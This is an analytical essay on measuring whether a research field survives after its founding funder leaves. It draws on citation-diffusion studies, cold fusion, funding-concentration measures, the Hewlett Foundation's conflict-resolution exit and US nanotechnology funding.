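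This model fitted 28 topics, including superconductivity and spin glasses. It did not fit silicon, lasers or density functional theory (a method for calculating the properties of materials), all of which grew at least as fast as physics as a whole. Attaccalite and Barland observe that these three topics had become important to industry or to other basic research, whereas the topics that faded had found limited uses elsewhere. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure use separately, but it suggests that a field lasts longer when people outside it need its results.

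A growing number of papers does not guarantee that a field is producing new ideas. In *Is the Scholarly Field of Entrepreneurship at Its End?*, Naudé (2024) found that the number of papers on entrepreneurship had grown by an average of 17% a year since 1961, while their average disruption score fell by a factor of 36 between the 1960s and the 2010s. A paper's disruption score is high when later papers cite it without also citing its references. Naudé takes the fall as tentative evidence that the field has exhausted its subject. But disruption scores have fallen across science, and a field can survive, in the sense of continuing to recruit, train and pay people, even if its papers contain few new ideas.

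### Diffusion and collapse

The best evidence that outside readers matter comes from biomedicine. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) studied 28,504 subfields containing nearly 1.9 million papers. Each subfield consisted of one paper by an elite scientist and the articles that the medical database PubMed lists as similar to it. The researchers asked whether a subfield was more likely to lose its readers suddenly if most of its citations had come from closely related research.

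They measured how close papers are in two spaces. They trained a neural network to turn each paper's list of authors into a point in a 100-dimensional space, which they call the social space, so that papers by people with the same collaborators lay close together. They built a scientific space in the same way from the subject headings that describe each paper's content. The distance between two papers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they lie in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A subfield's diffusion in a given year is the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them in that year or the one before.

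For each year, Kang and colleagues subtracted the citations a subfield had received two years earlier from those it received that year. They measured each change in standard deviations from that subfield's average change. They counted a change below −2.64, among the lowest 0.5% of all values, as a collapse if the later changes were also below average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or about 16%, collapsed.

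Subfields one standard deviation below the mean in social diffusion had 74% higher odds of collapse (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%) than those one standard deviation above it, after controlling for age, size, growth, citations and other factors. For the same difference in scientific diffusion, the odds were about 50% higher, based on the coefficient that Kang and colleagues report. By age 20, 22.5% of the subfields with the lowest social diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1% of those with the highest. Low diffusion is therefore a warning sign, but more than three-quarters of the least socially diffused subfields had not collapsed by that age.

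Two papers illustrate the difference. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it. The paper received 55% of its 887 citations within five years, and those who cited it later were no more socially distant from its authors than those who cited it first. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and Harvard eventually recommended retracting more than 30 of the group's papers. A paper from 2000 that helped found cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its 2,469 citations in its first five years, and its citations came from increasingly distant researchers. Kang and colleagues chose these as contrasting examples, and few collapses involve misconduct on that scale.

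Their explanation is that close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and equipment, so outsiders are less likely to be able to repeat their findings. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, make the related argument that the more scientists share data, methods and collaborators, the less their agreement adds to the value of their collective beliefs. (Evans also worked on the collapse study.) This is awkward for funders who try to create fields, because a founding programme is meant to produce a dense co-authorship network, and findings from such networks may not hold up when outsiders try to repeat them.

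A young funded field will have low social diffusion partly because its funder has paid the likely readers to work together. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that risky projects may need small, dense networks to get started, and they compared subfields of the same age. Low diffusion in the fifth year of a programme is therefore no great cause for concern. If the citations still come from the same circle in the fifteenth year, the field is probably at more risk. None of the collapses they studied was chosen because a funder had withdrawn, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to fields that lose their funding while they still have readers.

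Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six new grants per subfield by the end of 2019. The number of new grants peaked about seven years before the collapse and then fell more slowly than expected from the earlier trend. New grants are therefore weak evidence that other scientists still value a field's work.

### Cold fusion

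Cold fusion began in 1989, when the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that an experiment in Utah had given off more heat than chemistry could explain, and attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Most scientists soon rejected that explanation. No programme founded the field, but it is a hard test for any measure of survival because a small community has worked on it ever since.

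That community has held its own international conference every year or two since 1990. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of the subject, cites work from the fifteenth conference, held in Rome in 2009, and from the *Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science*, which uses the community's newer name for the subject. Someone who counted journals and conferences would conclude that the field had survived. The co-authorship evidence was less favourable, because the field's researchers never joined into a giant component.

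Cold fusion forms its own group on a citation map from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. A 1994 paper by Fleischmann, Pons and a colleague has all of its counted references inside the group, and two other papers from the early 1990s have 93%. A 2017 paper in a hydrogen energy journal has 63%. These figures overstate how inward-looking the community is, because KTH selects core papers partly for having many references inside their group. Still, a reader could easily mistake such a group for an unusually cohesive field.

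Growth in a field's literature is not enough to show whether the field survived. Eric Ackermann, a librarian at Radford University, looked for signs of a failed "information epidemic", a burst of papers on an idea that turns out to be wrong. He tested six possible signs on cold fusion and on polywater, a supposed new form of water. Four were distinctive of both: a founding paper, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, a similar one in the number of papers, and work in many disciplines. But successful fields can also begin with a famous paper and attract people from many disciplines, and any funded field might show the rise and fall when its money runs out. Ackermann tested only two known failures and called for comparisons with other literatures.

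A community can also be isolated because outsiders refuse to read or publish its work, which its members may believe is unfair. A low number of outside citations shows that the field's future depends on the people already in it, but it can't show who is right about the science.

### Borrowing by outsiders

A high or rising insider citation share can mean that a field has become cohesive or isolated. The evaluator can usually tell which by also looking at the number of outside citations. In these invented cases, a field received 1,000 citations a year while its programme was running.

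| | Citations from insiders | Citations from outsiders | Insider share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last funded years | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Later, if cohesive | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |
| Later, if isolated | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Later, if absorbed | 100 | 500 | 17% |

The share rises in both the cohesive and the isolated field, but only the isolated field has lost its outside readers. In the absorbed field, insiders have almost stopped publishing, while other disciplines use the field's work more than before.

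Papers outside a field sometimes cite it without using its work, as when a historian describes cold fusion or a physicist tries to refute it. The evaluator should therefore read a sample of the citing papers and count those that use the field's methods, data or results. It also helps to count citations by the insiders' former students and co-authors separately, because they may cite the field out of familiarity. Citations by people with no such connection are better evidence, although a method that has become routine may be used without being cited.

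Even citations from outside the field need a baseline, because ideas now spread less widely than they used to. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) compared the abstracts of biomedical papers that introduced a new concept with those of papers that later adopted it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than concepts from 1980, which they attribute largely to more specialised language. A field whose programme ended in 2015 may therefore attract fewer outside citations than one whose programme ended in 1985, even if both are equally healthy, so the evaluator should compare it with fields that began at about the same time.

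## Who pays after the founding programme stops

The most direct evidence that a field is self-sustaining is a record of who pays its researchers. If they got most of their money from one foundation in 2015, but from universities and several government agencies in 2025, they have shown that they can do without the foundation, whatever has happened to their journals or job titles. Funding records also show whose decisions could end the field, but they don't prove that its work is good, since funders often keep making new grants in a subfield after people have stopped reading its work.

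### Tracing the money

Evaluators have two main sources: the acknowledgements in which authors thank their funders, and the databases in which funders list their grants.

Acknowledgements connect money to particular papers, but authors often leave funders out. The National Academies Keck Futures Initiative gave small grants for interdisciplinary research in the United States. In 2011 its evaluators looked for papers from 14 projects on "smart prosthetics" and found 14 journal articles, only 10 of which acknowledged the initiative, according to the National Academies' *Collaborations of Consequence* (2018). Searching for the funder's name would have missed the other four. In 2018 staff searched for the name across all the initiative's subjects and found 179 papers. If authors had left out the initiative at the same rate, the true number would be about 250, though a rate based on 14 papers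 is very rough.

*Indicator-Assisted Evaluation and Funding of Research* (Boyack and Börner, 2003) cites earlier research which found that whether a funder is acknowledged depends heavily on how much support it gave. A founding funder that gives large grants will therefore get credit more reliably than the many smaller funders that might replace it. As a result, acknowledgements overstate how much a field depends on its founder and later understate the replacement money.

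Funder searches can also mislead about timing, because Web of Science, a large publication database, introduced its searchable funder field in about 2008. The Keck initiative was already making grants before then, but the search found hardly any papers from those years. An evaluator who used this field to study a programme that ran from 2000 to 2012 would see a sharp rise in papers acknowledging the programme around 2008, even if its actual output had not changed.

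Authors also seldom thank a university for their ordinary salaries, so acknowledgements omit much of the money behind permanent posts. The evaluator has to add it from staff lists and university budgets.

Grant databases give amounts and dates, which acknowledgements usually lack. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's record *University of Colorado Foundation at Boulder* lists a grant of $250,000 from the foundation's conflict resolution programme, awarded on 12 July 2004 for 18 months. Most of the money was probably spent in 2005, so it is better to spread each grant evenly over its term than to assign the whole sum to the year of the award. Here that gives about $14,000 a month until January 2006.

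This grant was meant to fund a series of smaller seed grants. A researcher who received one might well have thanked the University of Colorado, and an evaluator could then have mistaken the university for an independent funder. Evaluators should trace such regrants back to the original funder.

A funder's name can also cover several programmes. The Hewlett Foundation's *Meridian Institute* page lists a $15,000 grant from the conflict resolution programme in 2003, and another for work on farm policy that a group of foundations agreed to start in 2010. Counting all Hewlett money to the institute as support for conflict resolution would make it seem that the programme had never ended. Acknowledgements are little help in separating the programmes. Boyack and Börner cite an earlier study which found that acknowledgements reflected a funder's total output well but could not be traced to single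 grants.

### Concentration and replacement

With a yearly total for each funder, the evaluator can use three simple measures to describe how exposed the field is. Suppose four funders provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a field's $10 million annual budget.

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it is

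0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42.

The index is 1 if a single funder pays for everything and 1/n if n funders pay equal amounts. Dividing 1 by 0.42 gives 2.4, so this field's money is about as concentrated as if two or three funders paid equal amounts.

The second measure is the share of the money that remains when the largest funder is taken out, which is 40%.

The third is the replacement ratio: the new yearly money from other sources after the founding funder leaves, divided by what that funder used to give each year. If the other three funders together add $1.5 million a year to replace the founder's $6 million, the ratio is 0.25. The field then settles at $5.5 million, or 55% of its old budget. In general, if the departing funder's share was s and the replacement ratio is r, the new budget as a fraction of the old one is

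1 − s(1 − r).

If the founding programme provided 60% of a field's budget, other funders would need to replace about two-thirds of that money (a replacement ratio of 0.67) for the field to keep 80% of its budget. A field that got only 20% of its budget from the programme would keep 80% without any replacement.

Evaluators can only guess the replacement ratio until the founding programme stops paying. They can calculate the other two measures before then.

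After a real exit, evaluators should adjust the amounts for inflation and check whether the new money would have come anyway. If the other funders' support had been growing by $500,000 a year before the exit, three more years of the same growth would produce the whole $1.5 million. The field would still have the money, but the increase would not show that anyone had stepped in to replace the founding programme.

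### Taking the founder out of the data

The funder-removal test applies the second measure's logic to people and papers. The evaluator removes every person or paper that depends on one funder, then recalculates the field's other measurements.

When an evaluator uses papers, the result depends on how they treat papers with several funders, which are common. According to the National Academies, most of the 179 papers that acknowledged the Keck initiative also named other sources, such as the NSF and the NIH. Suppose that of 100 papers in a field, 30 name only the founding funder, 40 name the founding funder and one other, 20 name only other funders, and 10 name nobody. If the evaluator removes every paper that names the founding funder, 30 are left. If they remove only the papers that name the founding funder alone, 70 are left. If they count each shared paper as half, 50 are left.

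How to count the shared papers depends on what each funder paid for. A foundation that bought a microscope may have made a paper possible even though the NIH paid all the salaries, while another may have paid only for a trip to a conference. Unless the evaluator can ask the authors, it is best to report the whole range from 30 to 70. The 10 papers without acknowledgements add uncertainty, because some of their authors may have received the founder's money without mentioning it.

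To count dependent people, the evaluator needs a rule, such as including researchers if the founder pays at least half of their salary. The share of people who depend on a funder can differ a good deal from the funder's share of the money, since an equipment grant supports fewer people than fellowships of the same total value. The test is most useful when the evaluator also recalculates the co-authorship network without the dependent researchers. If 45 of 100 researchers depend on the founder, and they include the postdocs who linked the laboratories, the remaining 55 may no longer form a connected group.

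The test treats everybody else as if they would carry on unchanged, which is unlikely. It overstates the loss when other funders step in or universities hire the people whose grants have ended. It understates the loss when other funders follow the first one out. The example field could end up with any of these budgets:

| How the other three funders respond | Their yearly total | Replacement ratio | Field's budget compared with before |
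|---|---|---|---|
| They add a quarter of what the founder gave | $5.5 million | 0.25 | 55% |
| They change nothing | $4 million | 0 | 40% |
| They cut $1 million | $3 million | −0.17 | 30% |

Other funders might leave because they relied on the founder to judge projects, or because they had agreed to pay only if the founder did too. They may also find the work harder without it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *When Shift Happens*, which draws on interviews and focus groups with foundation staff and their partners, warns that the loss of a key funder or organiser can shift its work to partners who are already stretched. Evaluators can identify funders tied to the founder by looking for joint grants and matching conditions, and could then treat those funders as a single one in the removal test.

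### How new funders change the research

A field can replace all its lost funding and still change what it studies. In *Why Funding?*, Gläser and Velarde (2018) introduce a collection of studies on how funding arrangements affect the content of research. They argue that researchers adapt to the whole set of available funders, because the terms of each source affect how attractive the others are. When the founding programme ends, even researchers who never took its money may change their plans, because they face more competition for the remaining grants.

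The terms of the new money matter as well as the amount. Gläser and Velarde conclude that the less money researchers have from their own organisations, the more a funder's contract can steer their work. They also cite evidence that scientists with industry funding tend to adopt more applied research agendas. Suppose a foundation paid for ten-year projects and several agencies replaced it with three-year grants. The replacement ratio could be 1, but researchers might still be unable to continue the field's slowest experiments.

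Having many funders protects a field less if they all want similar things. One study in the collection, which followed three scientific innovations in four European countries, found that having more bodies with authority over research goals did not necessarily bring a greater variety of interests. Standard project lengths and budgets across funding agencies made it harder for researchers to depart from what their scientific communities expected. Four agencies with equal shares of a field's funding give a concentration index of 0.25, but if they have the same priorities and reviewers, a field that falls out of favour with one could soon lose all four.

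Researchers have some room to resist. Another study in the collection compared computer science in Nairobi and Kampala, where researchers used money from several foreign sources to build their own research agendas. It helped that computer science is cheap to start and can be divided into small projects. A field that needs a large shared laboratory would probably be harder to sustain on many small grants.

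An evaluator can check for such changes by comparing the topics of papers published before and after the founder left. But topics change in every field, and Gläser and Laudel's literature review, *Governing Science* (2016), found that little was known about how the governance of research affects its content. They recommend systematic comparisons to establish causes.

### What would have happened without the programme

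A field may thrive after its founding programme ends because it would have grown anyway. Cheap DNA sequencing, for example, might have led microbiologists to study buildings even without the Sloan Foundation's funding. To credit a programme with a field's survival, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened to the field without it. There are three main ways to do this, each of which needs a different comparison group but no new kind of data.

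An evaluator can pair each funded researcher with an unfunded one who had a similar discipline, career stage and publication record before the programme began. Madsen and Nielsen's study of British grant winners used this kind of matching, while Hicks and colleagues used a looser match. A study of survival would compare how much money each group later won from other sources. Even a close match can't account for differences that the records don't show, such as ambition or an existing interest in the subject.

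An evaluator can estimate the programme's effect on later funding by comparing the field with a similar one that got less money. Suppose a funded field's yearly income from other sources rises from $2 million to $5 million over fifteen years, while in a similar field without a founding programme it rises from $2 million to $4 million. The programme's apparent contribution is then $1 million a year, not $3 million. This assumes that the two fields would otherwise have grown equally, so the evaluator should check that they were growing at similar rates before the programme began. Subjects that the funder shortlisted but rejected would be good candidates for comparison.

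Fields with no targeted funding are hard to find, so it may be easier to compare fields whose budgets rose or fell unexpectedly, as Dugoua and colleagues did with energy technologies. In any such comparison, researchers may leave the poorer field for the richer one. The poorer field then shrinks because of the programme, which makes the programme's benefit look larger than it was.

Evaluators can compare rejected applicants who scored just below the cut-off with funded applicants who scored just above it. If a funder supports every proposal that scores at least 80 out of 100, applicants who scored 79 and 81 were probably almost equally good, so a large difference in their later careers is likely to be an effect of the grant. This is the most convincing of the three comparisons for individual researchers, but few applicants fall close to the line and funders often keep the scores secret.

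Rejected applicants are a useful comparison even if they were not close to the funding cutoff. Without them, Mancuso and Broström might have attributed all of the funded applicants' move towards the funder's topic to the grants.

Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones can miss a programme's effect on the field as a whole. If a foundation also pays for a journal and an annual conference, the rejected applicants can use both. The two groups might then have equally successful careers in a field that would not exist without the foundation. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to compare whole fields.

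Gläser and Velarde complain that most studies of funding look at a single programme and so produce few general findings. Combining these comparisons would help, but nobody kept the necessary records for many programmes that ended long ago.

### The Hewlett Foundation's exit from conflict resolution

Conflict resolution is the study and practice of settling disputes through negotiation, mediation and diplomacy. The Hewlett Foundation, a private American funder, began supporting the young field in 1984 and made its last grants in 2004. It spent $160 million on almost 900 grants to more than 320 organisations, according to its *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*. It and several other large foundations helped build 18 university centres and professional associations.

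This was a clean end, although spending tailed off gradually because the Colorado grant ran until January 2006. With a publication lag of two to three years, papers that Hewlett helped pay for probably kept appearing until 2008 or 2009. The foundation's retrospective, *The Hewlett Foundation's Conflict Resolution Program: Twenty Years of Field-Building*, came out in May 2005 (Hewlett Foundation, 2005), while that grant was still running and far too early to tell whether the field would last.

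The later evidence is mostly about individual organisations. PARCC, a research centre on conflict and collaboration at Syracuse University, describes itself as still active. Louis Kriesberg founded it in 1986 with Hewlett money. It was first known for work on intractable and international conflicts, and has since added environmental disputes, activism and, most recently, collaborative governance, in which public bodies make decisions together with the people affected. The centre attributes the wider range to the scholars who joined it. New funders might also have encouraged it, but the change may have begun before Hewlett left, because Hewlett had turned towards consensus-based approaches to public policy in 1992.

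One centre is weak evidence about the other 17. A proper follow-up would start with the full list from 2004 and establish which centres still exist, who pays their staff and whether they still do research on conflict. It should include centres that closed or merged, because surviving centres are much easier to find.

Evaluators should also ask who took over the work that Hewlett's staff had done. For the centres' 2002 conference in New York, a Hewlett programme officer became a main organiser of the discussion on international disputes, according to the CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings*. A replacement ratio based on grants would not count the loss of that help.

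Besides Hewlett, the field had money from the United States Institute of Peace, a body created by Congress that had been making grants since 1986. *Advances in Understanding International Peacemaking* puts the number of these grants at more than 1,700, nearly twice as many as Hewlett made. But the number of grants doesn't show how much money each funder gave, so it can't be used to calculate a concentration index. The institute also focused on international conflict, so its grants would have been of little use to researchers who studied, for example, mediation between neighbours or in American courts.

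Some of Hewlett's later grantees had little time to find other support. Eastern Mennonite University's *Institute Leaders Conferred in 2004* (2015) reports that the West Africa Peacebuilding Institute, an annual training course, opened in 2002 with a Hewlett grant for its first two years. In 2004, 26 peacebuilders met to compare their experience of such institutes and concluded that a new one needs at least three years of start-up funding. Four of the five initiatives that were still running had received early support from MCC, a Mennonite aid organisation. This suggests that a patient early sponsor helps, but the initiatives that closed may have had one too.

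Nobody can calculate Hewlett's replacement ratio without yearly totals from before and after 2004. The field fairly clearly didn't collapse, but it is much less clear whether it shrank. Peacebuilding, the part of the field that works in countries at risk of war, has since come to depend heavily on government funding. Peace News' *With the Peacebuilding Field Under Attack, Risks Abound* quotes Liz Hume, who directs an association of peacebuilding organisations. Hume said that cuts by Western governments, above all the United States, had "completely wiped out" some of the work of many members, though she had not yet seen any of them close.

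## Nanotechnology after its large research centres closed

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, where a substance can behave differently from a larger piece of the same material. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. President Clinton proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000, and President Bush signed it into law in 2003. Its total cost is nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026, which is more than sixty times what the Whitaker Foundation spent on biomedical engineering. The NNI is the closest thing nanotechnology has to a founding programme, although the NSF had been paying for shared laboratories in the field since 1977.

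### What ended and what continued

The initiative has partly ended. Most of the multidisciplinary research centres it paid for had lost their funding by the time Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) looked for the effects in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*. The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, also closed its programme of cancer nanotechnology centres and called this a "natural transition". Funders have reasons to describe any closure that way, but the budgets partly support the description. The NIH still spent $765 million on nanotechnology in 2024, more than any other agency, and the cancer institute kept its Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory.

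The NNI itself still exists. The request for 2025 was a record $2.2 billion, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget*. For 2026 the president asked for only $1.45 billion. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

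| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 764.9 | 761.7 | 459.0 | −40% |
| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 448.2 | 368.0 | −18% |
| NSF | 453.0 | 403.9 | 131.1 | −68% |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | 374.2 | 360.7 | 394.2 | +9% |
| All others | 186.3 | 147.9 | 96.8 | −35% |
| Total | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 | −32% |

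The 2026 column shows the president's budget request. Congress sets the budgets, so actual spending in 2026 may have been well above that.

The published totals also don't show how much of this money is targeted funding. The 2003 law created no new agency to pay for nanotechnology. Each agency spends from its own budget and reports the part it considers related to nanotechnology, so the total probably includes grants that researchers won in open competitions as well as grants from calls for nanotechnology. For example, agencies counted $230.5 million of small-business awards as nanotechnology in 2023, though some of those agencies had not named the subject in their calls. Grants from open competitions are better evidence that the field can survive, because they could continue even if the government stopped using the label "nanotechnology".

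Changes in what agencies report can also look like changes in funding. NASA's figures now include a division it used to omit. In 2020, the federal authority that buys emergency vaccines and drugs put $2.9 billion of supplementary money into nanotechnology, more than the whole initiative spent in 2024. The council leaves this money out of its chart of funding over time. An evaluator who included it would see funding rise sharply in 2020 and collapse by 2023.

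Federal nanotechnology funding appears well spread across agencies, but the same president proposes all their budgets and the same Congress approves them. The concentration index across agencies was 0.23 in 2024, about the same as if four or five agencies had given equal amounts. Without the NIH, the field would have kept 66% of its federal money. The 2026 request, however, would have cut three of the four largest contributors at once. Increases elsewhere, nearly all at the Department of War, would have replaced about 5% of the money lost.

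The initiative's spending has also shifted towards applications and devices, which took less than 24% of it in 2016 and more than 38% in 2024. The military contributed less than $150 million in 2016, and more than double that contribution was requested for 2026. The council presents these changes as a sign that the technology is maturing, which is plausible. They also leave researchers with basic questions about matter at this scale more dependent on the NSF and the Department of Energy, both of which were due for cuts.

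### The shared laboratories

Nanotechnology needs cleanrooms and electron microscopes that many universities can't afford. From 2015 the NSF paid 16 university sites to open their facilities to outsiders, in a network called the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI). NNCI (2026) puts the NSF's spending at about $165 million over ten years. In the tenth year more than 15,000 people used the network's 2,200 tools. About 3,900 of them were external users from more than 230 American academic institutions, almost 1,000 companies, and elsewhere.

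The network officially ended in August 2025. Thirteen of the 16 sites continued under no-cost extensions, which give grantees more time to spend remaining grant money but no new funding. The usage figures run from October 2024 to September 2025, so they cover only one month after the official end and are of little help in judging how the sites have managed since.

The laboratories probably won't close for lack of the NSF money, which came to about $1 million per site per year. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* prices an advanced transmission electron microscope at $3–4 million, plus $200,000–300,000 a year for a service contract. No site could have bought one with its NSF award alone. The review also lists 15 major universities that run nanotechnology facilities outside the network, though nearly all such facilities began with federal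 money and still apply for federal grants to buy equipment.

If the network's money stopped for good, researchers at the host universities would probably keep their microscopes. Outsiders would be more likely to lose access, because the NSF's money helped pay for the staff who trained them. Georgia Tech (2026), which coordinated the network, gives the example of an undergraduate from Berry College who used its microscopes because his own college had nothing suitable. An evaluator should therefore count external users separately after 2025, because the total number of users could hold steady while the number of external users falls.

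The NSF has planned a successor to the NNCI. Its call for proposals, *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)*, offers between $12 million and $20 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for 8 to 16 sites. The NNCI received an average of $16.5 million a year, so the network's replacement ratio would be between 0.7 and 1.2 before adjusting for inflation. But the new sites must also serve quantum information science, which uses the quantum behaviour of matter for computing, communication and measurement, so less of the money will go to nanotechnology. Sites may not spend any of the money on building, buying, maintaining or repairing physical infrastructure.

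It is unclear whether anyone has received this money. Applications closed on 14 May 2026, and the NSF seems not to have announced any awards by early December, about fifteen months after the NNCI ended. The federal notice, NSF's *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)* (2026), last updated on 5 October, lists 16 expected awards but no winners. Georgia Tech's article of 31 August describes NQNI as carrying on the old network's principles but doesn't name any winners either.

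The budget request included only $4.2 million for all of the NSF's nanotechnology infrastructure in 2026, about a third of the minimum that the call offered. Either the NSF expected more from Congress or it intends to count most of the new network as quantum research. The second explanation is plausible because the NSF has already awarded nearly $20 million to the University of Colorado Boulder for a "National Quantum Nanofab", a laboratory for making nanoscale devices. If other laboratories are also labelled as quantum research, spending on nanotechnology will appear to fall even though researchers are using the same kinds of machines.

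More than 50 teams applied in 2015 for the network's 16 awards. To test what the network achieved, an evaluator could compare the universities that won with those that lost, counting their nanotechnology papers and outside users before 2015, during the awards and after 2025. The winners may have had better laboratories to begin with, so the comparison should focus on how each university changed.

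### Counting the papers

The number of nanotechnology papers published worldwide kept rising as American funding declined. Wang and colleagues counted 98,427 in 2007, 149,950 in 2012 and 216,459 in 2017. Growth slowed a little, from about 8.8% a year in the first five years to 7.6% in the next five.

These numbers depend on what counts as a nanotechnology paper. Wang and colleagues used a search with nine parts, which they ran on Web of Science:

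| Part | What it finds | Records, 1991–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any word beginning with "nano" | 1,505,890 |
| 2 | Quantum dots, wells and wires, and two related terms | 176,358 |
| 3 | Self-assembly* | 150,199 |
| 4 | Methods of microscopy and spectroscopy* | 296,829 |
| 5 | Particular materials and devices, such as graphene and molecular motors | 380,170 |
| 6 | Closely related terms, such as "2D material"* | 12,656 |
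| 7 | More loosely related terms, such as "biosensor"* | 345,900 |
| 8 | Journals with "nano" or "fullerene" in the title | 117,346 |
| 9 | Everything in Web of Science's own nanotechnology category | 478,680 |
| Total | Papers found by at least one part | 2,313,133 |

In the parts with an asterisk, a paper counts only if its record also contains a word from a second list, such as "film", "array" or "quantum". Many papers match several parts, so the rows add up to more than the total. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and false matches, such as papers on the film *Nanook of the North* or on sodium nitrite, whose formula, NaNO2, begins with the letters "nano". That left about 2.2 million papers.

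Roughly a third of the papers counted contain no word beginning with "nano", so a search for that prefix alone would miss them. A search using only the database's own category would miss more than three-quarters of the field.

Widening the definition of a field can inflate its measured growth. Wang and colleagues applied their whole list of search terms to every year, which avoids the error of using a short list for the early years and a longer one for the later years. But they looked for new terms in papers from 2015 to 2017, so the 35 or so that they added favour subjects that were popular then. Suppose the old list finds 100 papers in 2007 and 150 in 2017, and the new terms add 2 and 30. Measured growth in the same literature then rises from 50% to 76%.

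Keeping the old list, which dated from about 2008, would have caused the opposite error. It lacked phosphorene, borophene and other materials that researchers took up later, so the field would have seemed to slow down merely because its vocabulary had changed. The additions brought in too few papers to explain a doubling. In three parts of the search the new terms added less than 10%, and the database's category contributed about 8% of the final set. Even if the additions had made up 15% of the papers in 2017 and none in 2007, the count without them would still have grown by 87%.

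I would worry more about who decided what was relevant, if the exact size of the field mattered.

Alan Porter, who had tracked nanotechnology for years but was not a nanotechnology researcher, made most of the judgements about which search terms to include by reading samples of 20 records. The term for two-dimensional materials was included because 14 of its 20 records seemed relevant, while atomic layer deposition was left out because only 2 did. Samples this small are imprecise. With 14 relevant records, the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Relabelling of existing work and the growth of the database also inflate the count.

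The figures stop in 2017, which is a bigger problem for a study of survival. With a publication lag of two to three years, many papers from that year would have reported work done when more of the centres were still open. The National Academies' review is more recent but uses a cruder method. It searches Scopus, another large publication database, for words beginning with "nano", excluding units such as "nanometre" and "nanosecond". The papers it found were still growing as a share of all papers, though more slowly than before. This growing share is better evidence that interest in the subject outlasted the centres than the raw totals are.

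The National Academies attribute the especially fast growth between 2004 and 2009 to the 2003 law. The law can't be the whole explanation, because the data cover the whole world and few papers from grants awarded under the law would have appeared before 2006.

### Journals and the nano label

Web of Science created its category for nanoscience and nanotechnology in 2005 with 27 journals, and by 2017 the category had 92. Yet its share of all nanotechnology papers fell from 28% in 2007 to 24% in 2012 and 21% in 2017. The number of papers in the category grew by 62%, while the number of nanotechnology papers outside it grew by 143%.

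Publishers may have started some of the new journals more to earn fees than to meet researchers' needs, and the database's staff decide which journals belong in the category. Both factors would tend to raise the category's share. The share fell anyway, which is fairly strong evidence that nanotechnology was spreading into the journals of other disciplines.

Chemistry gained the most, with its journals' share of nanotechnology papers rising from 36% in 2007 to 44% in 2017, while the share in physics journals fell from 39% to 28%. (A journal can belong to several disciplines, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The number of papers in physics journals still rose by 56%, so physicists had not abandoned the subject. The number of papers outside the main disciplines more than tripled, led by optics, polymer science and energy. By 2017 nanotechnology papers had appeared in 249 of the database's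 252 categories.

Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, studied the communities that gathered around nanotechnology, including futurists, government officials, entrepreneurs and university scientists. Some took up the nanotechnology label when it brought money and attention, and later dropped it. A count of self-described nanotechnologists would have shown them leaving the field, even if they went on doing the same work.

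The prefix "nano" has lasted better than the name "nanotechnology", probably because it is a useful description of size. A chemist who writes "nanoparticle" in an abstract may not consider herself a nanotechnologist. The rising share of papers with "nano" words therefore shows that researchers still study things of this size, but it is weak evidence that they feel they belong to a common field.

The names of new subjects may not contain the prefix "nano". Wang and colleagues used software to find terms whose use had accelerated between 2013 and 2017, and listed the 22 that scored highest. Only two, "triboelectric nanogenerator" and "cellulose nanofiber", contain "nano". Most of the others are names of batteries, chemical reactions and thin materials. If researchers writing about these subjects stop mentioning nanometres, a search for the prefix will miss their papers.

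Institutions can also drop the word "nanotechnology". The NNCI lists Georgia Tech's cleanroom as part of an Institute for Electronics and Nanotechnology, but the network's director works for the university's Institute for Matter and Systems. The field's advocates, by contrast, apply the label broadly. The National Academies list the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, for computational protein design and related work, among those that drew on nanotechnology's ideas, capabilities or infrastructure. Under a definition that broad, the field would almost certainly count as having survived.

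### Degrees, co-authors and citations

Nanotechnology never had many degree programmes of its own. According to the National Academies, the United States has few at any level, and students learn the subject while taking degrees in physics, chemistry, engineering, materials science or the life sciences. One exception is the Joint School of Nanoscience and Nanoengineering in North Carolina, which two universities run together.

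Few universities ever offered nanotechnology degrees, so their scarcity now is not a sign of decline. But it means that few universities need to replace a retiring nanotechnologist to keep a degree running, and a chemistry department could instead hire someone who works on another subject. Counts of nanotechnology graduates would also miss nearly everyone who trained in the subject. Dissertations would be a better measure. So would degrees earned by people who used the shared laboratories, and the NNCI records those degrees.

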